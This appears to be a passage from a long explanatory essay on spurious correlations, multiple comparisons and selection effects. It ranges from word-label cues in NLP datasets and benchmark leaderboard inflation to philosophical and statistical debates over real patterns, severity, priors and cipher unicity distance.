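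The study also found that none of 1,386 comparisons survived a false discovery rate correction. This result is more striking but less informative, because 672 of the comparisons used only six cases by design. The test reverses the signs of the six differences in all 64 possible ways, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. None of those 672 comparisons could have survived the correction unless more than 860 of the 1,386 had p-values that low.

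### Words that give away the answer

Models can pick up irrelevant cues from training data in which those cues happen to predict the answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a simple way to find such cues. One of their examples was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are about equally common, so a word that carries no information should appear with each label a third of the time. For each word and label, they calculated

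z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is 1/3.

They tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must have the same label 57% of the time to reach this threshold, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. Very many words passed. Some, like "nobody", almost always indicate a contradiction. Others are ordinary words, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z for the neutral label. The test treats every occurrence as independent, as the faulty tests of "Matilda" did, so its p-values may be too small if a few people wrote many of the sentences.

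Even a slight habit among the people who write a dataset can produce such words. Suppose a word should be equally common with each of two labels, but writers discard a share r of the negative examples that contain it. Of the remaining examples with the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) will be positive. If r is 10%, that share is 52.6%. This bias would be undetectable in 100 occurrences of the word but would have a z-score of 5.3 in 10,000. As with the mislabelled tweets, more data makes the bias more statistically significant without reducing it.

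To see whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words instead of sentences. The average probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. This suggests that the model learned the associations, but it may rely on them less when given whole sentences, as it is in practice.

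Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, since a review can say that a film was far from amazing. They accept that the word is useful for sorting real reviews, but they object to treating a high score as evidence of understanding when a model could have got it by looking for "amazing". A correlation can therefore support one claim while weakening the evidence for another.

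### Informative words and irrelevant words

Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this definition combines two properties, either of which can occur without the other. A word is informative if it helps to predict the label, and irrelevant, in the causal sense, if replacing it would leave the label unchanged.

Suppose 75% of the pizza reviews in a dataset are positive, compared with 25% of the sushi reviews. The word "pizza" then helps predict whether a review is positive, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" does not make the review less positive. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail wherever people prefer sushi.

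Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of reviews that call the food "delicious", "disappointing", "not delicious" and "not disappointing". Half the reviews with "delicious" are positive and half are negative, so the word is uninformative on its own and would pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the meaning. Such balance is very unlikely in real text, so nearly every word that matters will also be informative.

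Eisenstein concluded that an informative word is a problem mainly if the label does not depend on it, and that finding such words requires knowledge of the subject. Word counts alone cannot show whether the label depends on "pizza" or "delicious". Yang and colleagues also needed such knowledge to exclude questions in which gender was medically relevant. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), however, argues that the label does depend on many of the features that mislead models in language tasks, so neither balancing those features in the data nor training a model to ignore them is the right remedy.

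Balancing the data may not stop a model from relying on a word, even one that is truly irrelevant. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2024) reweighted training examples to reduce thousands of correlations between words and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong signs of the same biases, and the bias from some two-word phrases got worse.

### Which cue a model learns

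When two cues predict the label equally well, the training data cannot determine which one a model should use. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 trained a small language model to separate Spanish passages containing computer code from English passages without code. The model could succeed by recognising either the language or the code. When tested on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code, it sorted them by language. Held-out passages of the original two kinds would not have revealed this, because the two cues always agree in them.

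The author repeated this with 663 different pairs drawn from 37 features, including tone, capital letters and whether a passage was truthful. Each feature could be given a single strength, and the difference between two strengths predicted which feature the model would follow. For pairs not used to calculate the strengths, the prediction was right 92% of the time for models whose weights had been retrained and 96% of the time for probes.

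Language and odd spellings such as "l33t" were among the strongest features, while lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest. A detector trained to find lies could therefore learn to detect style instead if the lies in its training data also differed in style from the true statements. In one case, a model trained on pairs that differed in both tone and truthfulness classified a passage by its flat tone, even though every sentence in it was false.

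For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how much it changed the model's average activations, so a feature present in every word had an advantage over one that required judgement. The size of this change explained much less about the retrained models. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually helped those models but barely affected the probes. Adding examples that break the link, such as English code labelled as code, was a more direct remedy. It made the model follow the intended feature on the remaining combination in 69% of pairs, but usually failed when the other feature was much stronger. Another language model wrote most of the passages, so the ranking of features may be partly specific to its style.

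### The best of many models

A high score can also mislead when nobody has relied on a cue, because people choose models by their scores. Suppose several models would each solve 70% of all possible tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark tests them on 500. The standard error of each score is about two percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will on average be:

| Number of equally good models | Expected top score |
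|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 74.1% |

The top score overstates the winner's ability because it was partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The effect is usually smaller on real benchmarks, since all the models attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly sampled 268 tasks at random with replacement and found the top-scoring model in each sample. They averaged how far that model's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, then adjusted for the smaller sample size. By this estimate, the top score of 79.2%, shared by two models, was 0.9 points too high. The tasks could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models.

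Xu and colleagues also point out that the record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven records were not necessarily due to luck, because the previous record was probably inflated too, and much of the inflation cancels out when one record is compared with the next.

The winner's curse becomes unfair when one company can enter many models and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that this was possible on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

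To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the advantage of private testing, but they report its size inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

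Part of such a gain can be real. The margins of error for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about 22 points too high by chance. If their true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring one would score about 46 points above average, and about 35 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for it. A company that tests many versions may therefore get a better model as well as an inflated score.

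Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they did not show how much the practice helped Llama 4. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Rescoring the chosen version using only votes cast after it was chosen would remove the part of its lead that came from luck.

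## What makes a pattern real, and whether the search behind it matters

When a company tests 27 private versions of a model and publishes the best score, the votes behind that score are real, but statisticians disagree about whether testing the other 26 makes the score weaker evidence. Some think the strength of evidence depends on how someone found it, while others think only the data matter. Their dispute rests on the philosophical question of what it means to call a pattern in data real.

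### A description shorter than the data

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used pictures to examine whether beliefs are real. Each picture has 900 dots that form five black bars on white, except that a computer has switched some dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead describe the bars and list the switched dots. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds it.

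Suppose it takes 60 bits to describe the bars and state the number of exceptions. The simplest way to list the exceptions is to give the position of each, which takes 10 bits per exception. It is more efficient to number all the possible sets of exceptions and give the number of the right set. The table gives the total length of each description.

| Switched dots | Positions one by one | Efficient code |
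|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | 130 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 960 bits | 478 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | 785 bits |
| 300 (33%) | 3,060 bits | 881 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | 955 bits |

With the efficient code, the bars count as real until somewhat more than a third of the dots are wrong. When 50% are wrong, the picture is pure noise, and mentioning the bars only makes the description longer. In borderline cases, whether the bars count as real depends on the language of the description. If describing them took 20 more bits, the bars in the picture with 300 switched dots would no longer count as real. The choice of language hardly matters for long data, because translating between two general programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits.

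Dennett argued that naming a picture "F" and sending that one letter doesn't count as a short description, because a system of description has to cover every possible picture, and naming them all would take 900 bits per name. The same reasoning applies to searches. If a program tries 1,024 candidate patterns, its description of the data must include which one it chose, and that takes 10 bits. Fewer than one random series in 2^m can be shortened by more than m bits, so including those 10 bits amounts to requiring a result 1,024 times less probable, which is the Bonferroni correction in another form.

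Dennett's test allows several real patterns in the same data. He imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. If both make money, both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on how much effort and error each gambler can tolerate.

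The main objection is that a short description can still mislead about causes. If a scanner misreads the same letter on every page printed before 1800, the error is easy to describe and would shorten any description of the scans. By Dennett's test it is a real pattern in the scans, but it is spurious as evidence about spelling, so a historian who attributes it to a change in spelling is wrong.

Some philosophers therefore require more. Jerry Fodor, as Dennett describes him, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought this too strict, because many small processes can together produce an orderly result without any of them following the rule. Evolution shaped birds' wings to fit the principles of aerodynamics, but no part of a bird contains a statement of those principles. In *Really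 Real Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a test between these positions, based on the length of the shortest program that translates the states of a physical system into the pattern. If the program has to be very long, as with the highly flexible maps that matched algorithms to untrained networks, the pattern probably comes from the translation.

### Patterns that extend to new cases

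Jones and Brown get rich only if their patterns continue. McAllister, a philosopher of science, attributes two criteria to Dennett, economy of description and projectability. A pattern is projectable if finding it in some cases gives reason to expect it in others. Nelson Goodman had shown in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how hard it is to say which patterns are projectable.

Goodman invented the word "grue". In one version, an object is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence to date fits the prediction that an emerald dug up in 2051 will be green just as well as it fits the prediction that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

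Whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which words the language already has, so the date in the definition of "grue" isn't a good reason to reject it. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Preferring the shorter description doesn't help either, because which description is shorter also depends on the language's existing words.

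Goodman answered that we should project the words that people have successfully projected in the past, such as "green". This describes scientific practice fairly well, but it is a weak guide for automated searches, which produce thousands of descriptions with no such history. Ordinary descriptions can also cause the same problem as "grue". In the congressional speeches of 2005–07, "Republican" and "member of the majority party" picked out the same speakers. Only knowledge of how Congress works, or speeches from another period, could show which description to project.

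### Coincidences and unavoidable order

Sometimes no description of a pattern is projectable because the pattern is a coincidence. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller wrote in 1989 that with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* repeats their example: if something has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to each of 250 million Americans every day, it will happen about 250 times a day, or more than 90,000 times a year.

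Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, quotes another of Diaconis and Mosteller's examples, a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice, at reported odds of 1 in 17 trillion. Those are the odds of a particular person winning two particular draws with one ticket for each. But millions of people buy tickets week after week, and Diaconis and Mosteller cited a calculation that a double winner was more likely than not to appear somewhere in the United States within seven years.

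Diaconis and Mosteller also warned that people count near misses as matches. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about even. If birthdays one day apart also count, 14 people are enough for the same chance, and seven are enough if birthdays within a week of each other count. Someone who decides what counts as a match only after seeing the data can find a coincidence almost anywhere. But Diaconis and Mosteller also listed hidden causes as a source of coincidences, so an analyst who finds one should still look for a cause.

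Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, made the stronger claim that every sufficiently large database must contain arbitrary correlations. They were answering the journalist Chris Anderson, who had argued in 2008 that with enough data, correlations could replace scientific theories. They used Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order is unavoidable.

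In the standard example, any party of six includes either three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Pick one guest, Anna. Among the other five, there must be at least three she knows or at least three she doesn't. Suppose she knows three of them. If any two of those three know each other, those two and Anna all know one another. Otherwise, the three are all strangers to one another. If there are instead three she doesn't know, the same argument works with "know" and "don't know" swapped.

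Strings of digits behave similarly. The string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal intervals. Adding a 0 to the end creates such a trio at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a trio. The general theorem covers any rule that sorts pairs, or larger groups, of items into a fixed number of classes. A large enough collection always contains a subset of any chosen size in which every group belongs to the same class.

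This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that regularity alone is evidence of a law, but it is much less useful for judging a particular finding. One reason is that the theorem doesn't specify which class the regularity will belong to. If a program sorts pairs of variables into "correlated" and "uncorrelated", a large enough database must contain a big group of variables that are all correlated with one another or a big group that are all uncorrelated. An uncorrelated group would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correlation in the ordinary sense.

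The guaranteed patterns are also much weaker than what chance usually produces. A string needs 1,132 binary digits before six equal digits at equal intervals become unavoidable. If the digits come from coin tosses, the longest such sequence will typically have about 16. To judge whether 16 is surprising, an analyst needs a null model, and the theorem can't replace one. The theorem also doesn't make every such sequence suspect, since a sequence of 40 would occur by chance in only about one in 33 million strings of 1,132 digits.

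Calude and Longo also concluded that most correlations in large databases are spurious. They defined a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and pointed out that nearly all long strings are random, meaning that no program can shorten them much. The chance that a random string of 2,048 bits can be shortened by 13.6% is below 10^−82. But real databases are not random picks from all possible strings. Ordinary compression programs shorten English text by more than half, so a collection of novels is an extreme exception among possible strings. We can therefore infer little about the share of spurious patterns in an actual database from the fact that nearly all possible databases are patternless.

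### The same data after a large search

Suppose two psychologists have identical data on anxiety and use of the word "tired", with a p-value of 0.0001 for the association. One tested only that word, while the other tested 10,000 words and reported the one with the lowest p-value. If no word were related to anxiety and the tests were independent, a search of 10,000 words would produce at least one p-value this low 63% of the time.

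The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that the psychologist who searched has much weaker evidence. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity of the test. The single test was severe because it would almost never have produced such a result by chance, whereas the search would usually have found some word to report even if there were no real pattern, so it was not a severe test. Rubin (2025) explains that, on this view, selective reporting matters because it makes a procedure more likely to pass false claims.

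Mayo objects to only some claims built from the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Mayo's example of calculating a class's average test score from a list of the students' scores. The result fits the scores by construction, but if the average were different, the calculation would have shown it. By contrast, one study looked for correlations between many ways of raising infants and many later traits, such as nail-biting. It was almost bound to find some strong correlations, so the ones it found were weak evidence of a real connection.

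Others hold that the evidence in the data depends only on the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observed data under each competing hypothesis. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. If the researcher had planned to toss it 12 times, the p-value for a fair coin, counting only an excess of heads, is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is 0.033, which is significant at the usual threshold. Yet under either plan, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time would produce this same sequence 4.8 times as often as a fair coin would. Supporters of the likelihood view find it absurd that the researcher's private intentions should change the strength of the evidence.

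A search can always find a hypothesis with a high likelihood, which is a problem for this view. Someone who has seen the 12 tosses can propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, compared with 1 in 4,096 for a fair coin, so the likelihoods favour it 4,096 to 1. Supporters can reply that the evidence is that strong, but that nobody had any reason to believe such a hypothesis beforehand. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a researcher cannot decide what to believe after a search from likelihoods alone.

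### The case against corrections

The epidemiologist Rothman (1990) objected to corrections on different grounds in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. A test at the 0.05 level has the same 5% risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis whether the researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. Researchers who test more hypotheses make more mistakes simply because they make more statements. Rothman compared a correction to an insurance policy that protects researchers against false findings but causes them to miss real ones.

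*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls this the clearest objection to corrections. Rothman thought corrections rest on two mistaken presumptions, that chance explains most unusual findings and that nobody would want to follow up a finding that may be due to chance. He argued that science assumes nature follows regular laws, and that researchers should be willing to explore leads that may fail. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, agreed that readers should judge a result by the methods behind it, not by how many other comparisons the researcher made.

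This argument rests partly on a misunderstanding, because Rothman wrote as if corrections were relevant only if every null hypothesis is true. Frane replied that the Bonferroni correction limits the risk of a false finding even when some effects are real. Rothman is right that the risk for each true null hypothesis stays at 5%. But a list of findings can still be mostly false if few candidates were real, as with the psychologist's 10,000 words. Epidemiologists usually have some reason to suspect each exposure they study, but there is no such reason to suspect any particular word when a program tests a whole dictionary. Following up false leads also takes more work when there are hundreds of them.

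### Prior probabilities and partial pooling

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior probability, the probability of a claim before the new data. The odds on the claim after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose a program examines 10,000 candidates, one of which is real, and the evidence for one of them favours the claim 100 to 1. The odds are then

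(1 / 9,999) × 100 ≈ 1 / 100,

so the claim has a probability of about 1%. To see why it is so low, suppose a real candidate always produces evidence this strong and an unreal one does so 1% of the time. The search will then turn up the real candidate and about 100 unreal ones. If a doctor already thought a claim as likely as not, the same evidence would raise its probability to 99%.

On this view, the size of a search matters only if it is evidence about the prior. When a program tries every word, most of the words must get a low prior, because most have nothing to do with anxiety. But the doctor's claim would still have a probability of 99% even if the doctor's computer also tested 9,999 unrelated claims overnight. Mayo would want to know whether the doctor would have reported one of those other claims instead.

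A Bayesian reader should want to know that too if the doctor publishes only the best result. Suppose a journal reports that one of 100 tests gave a p-value below 0.01, without identifying the tests. Chance alone would produce at least one such result 63% of the time, so even if a real effect were certain to produce one, the report would favour a real effect by only 1.6 to 1. Under the likelihood view, readers still have to account for selection, because they must calculate the probability of what they actually learned, and a report of the best result is different from a report of all of them.

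Priors are hard to choose, and a researcher could pick a convenient one. *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) takes the prior largely from the data. Its method, partial pooling, treats the effects in a study as related and moves each estimate towards the overall average, with imprecise estimates moving furthest. In a trial of coaching for a college admission test in eight American schools, the separate estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28. After partial pooling, they ranged from gains of 5 to 11 points.

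For the difference between two equally precise estimates, partial pooling multiplies z, the difference divided by its standard error, by

1 / √(1 + s²/v²),

where s is the standard error of each estimate and v is the standard deviation of the true effects. If s is 10 and v is 5, this factor is 0.45, and a z of 3 falls to 1.3. If the true effects vary far more than the errors, the factor is close to 1 and almost nothing changes.

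Gelman and colleagues simulated the eight schools 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 5 points among the true effects, and compared every pair of schools.

| | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant difference | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant differences in the right direction | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |

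With separate estimates, the worse school appeared better in more than a third of the significant differences. Partial pooling removed most of these errors without correcting for the number of comparisons, but it rarely found any difference.

Gelman and colleagues rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry more about getting its size or direction wrong. They accept that correcting for multiple comparisons can be sensible when effects are very close to zero. For example, one study found that people rated "very attractive" had more daughters than others (52% compared with 44%, p = 0.015). There were about 20 ways to make such a comparison, and real differences in the sex ratio are usually below one percentage point. A Bonferroni correction would have excluded the result. In a blog comment, Gelman (2008) warned that researchers who don't use partial pooling have to worry about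 multiple comparisons.

Partial pooling needs a realistic model of how the true effects vary. A single bell curve may suit eight schools, but it fits the psychologist's 10,000 words poorly. The 9,900 unrelated words would make the estimated variation small, so the method would shrink the 100 real associations too. A model in which most effects are negligible and a few are large would work better. In either model, the results for other words affect the estimate for "tired" because they are evidence about typical effects. This gives a Bayesian some of the caution that Mayo asks for, but for a different reason. Neither approach would detect that every "Matilda" came from one novel.

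### Predicting and fitting afterwards

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts it was built to fit. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the timing, gives the hypothesis more support. The argument fits automated searches well, because when a program generates thousands of hypotheses, there is usually no other reason to believe any of them.

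The philosopher Patrick Maher offered an example in favour of prediction. Alice watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts heads for the next. Ben predicted all 100 tosses before the first one, has been right 99 times, and also predicts heads for the last. Most people would trust Ben far more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so Ben very probably has a reliable method, even if nobody knows what it is. Marc Lange pointed out that if the tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, Alice's prediction would be as good as Ben's, because everyone could see the pattern.

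In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) traced the advantage of prediction to the risk of overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern. If ten points lie on a straight line apart from small random errors, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them exactly, while the best straight line misses most of them slightly. But when forecasting the next point, the line's typical error is about 1.2 times the size of the random errors, compared with about 430 times for the curve.

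Someone who has never seen the data cannot overfit them, so a successful prediction is a sign that a theory is not overfitted. Hitchcock and Sober suggested that fitting a theory to data already seen is a flawed method only if nothing guards against overfitting. A researcher who penalises every adjustable parameter in a curve may do as well as one who predicted the points. Whether a theory came before the data therefore matters most when nobody can inspect how the theory was made. People can often inspect an automated search, and testing its fitted claims on held-out data turns them into predictions.

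Prediction also has a disadvantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the hypothesis came after them. Someone who has already announced a prediction has a motive to make the data fit it. The critics of the Genesis experiment suspected something like this, since the hypothesis came before the second list of names.

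### A search through 10^26 keys

Dennett compared finding the right description of a system to a cryptographer's work on a new text. Decipherment can involve searching through far more possibilities than there are words in any dictionary, yet it can end in near certainty. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26, so specifying one takes about 88 bits.

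Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how much text is needed to identify the right key. English is highly redundant, because most strings of letters are not English. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits, but a letter in ordinary text adds only about 1.5 bits of new information. Each letter therefore provides about 3.2 bits of evidence against wrong keys. If wrong keys turn the cipher into random letters, the expected number that still produce acceptable English after N letters is

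2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

| Letters | Expected number of wrong keys that fit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 million |
| 28 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 1 in 200 |
| 40 | 1 in 800 billion |

The expected number of readings that fit falls to about one at a length called the unicity distance, here roughly 28 letters. Beyond that length, only one reading is likely to fit, so the message is identifiable. In Bayesian terms, each key has a prior probability of 1 in 4 × 10^26, and each letter that makes sense multiplies the key's odds by about nine, so forty letters are enough to overcome the prior.

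The figures are rough. Many of the wrong keys at 20 letters differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain, so they give the same reading. But very short texts are less redundant than the estimate of 3.2 bits assumes, because much of the redundancy comes from context. Shannon reported that in practice 20 letters usually have several solutions that are easy to find, while 30 letters nearly always have only one.

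The calculation assumes that the key stays fixed. Suppose the solver may instead choose among four meanings for a symbol each time it occurs. This adds 2 bits of freedom per letter, which reduces the evidence from 3.2 bits to 1.2 and raises the unicity distance to about 74 letters. With ten meanings per symbol, the solver gains 3.3 bits of freedom per letter, which is more than the 3.2 bits of evidence. No amount of text would then single out a reading, and the solver could read almost anything into a long book. A solver who may drop letters, rearrange them or correct supposed spelling mistakes has the same kind of freedom.

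Anyone can check a proposed solution without knowing how the solver found it, by applying the key to the whole text and seeing whether the result makes sense throughout. Armies in the Napoleonic Wars often used codes with hundreds of numbers for letters, syllables and words. A code that assigns 1,000 numbers to 1,000 such units has a key of about 8,500 bits, and determining all of it would take about 2,700 letters of text. In a shorter message, the common numbers may be certain while a number that occurs once, perhaps for a general's name, remains a guess. Another message in the same code can test that guess, as can a record of where the general was that week, provided the solver did not use that evidence to work out the key.
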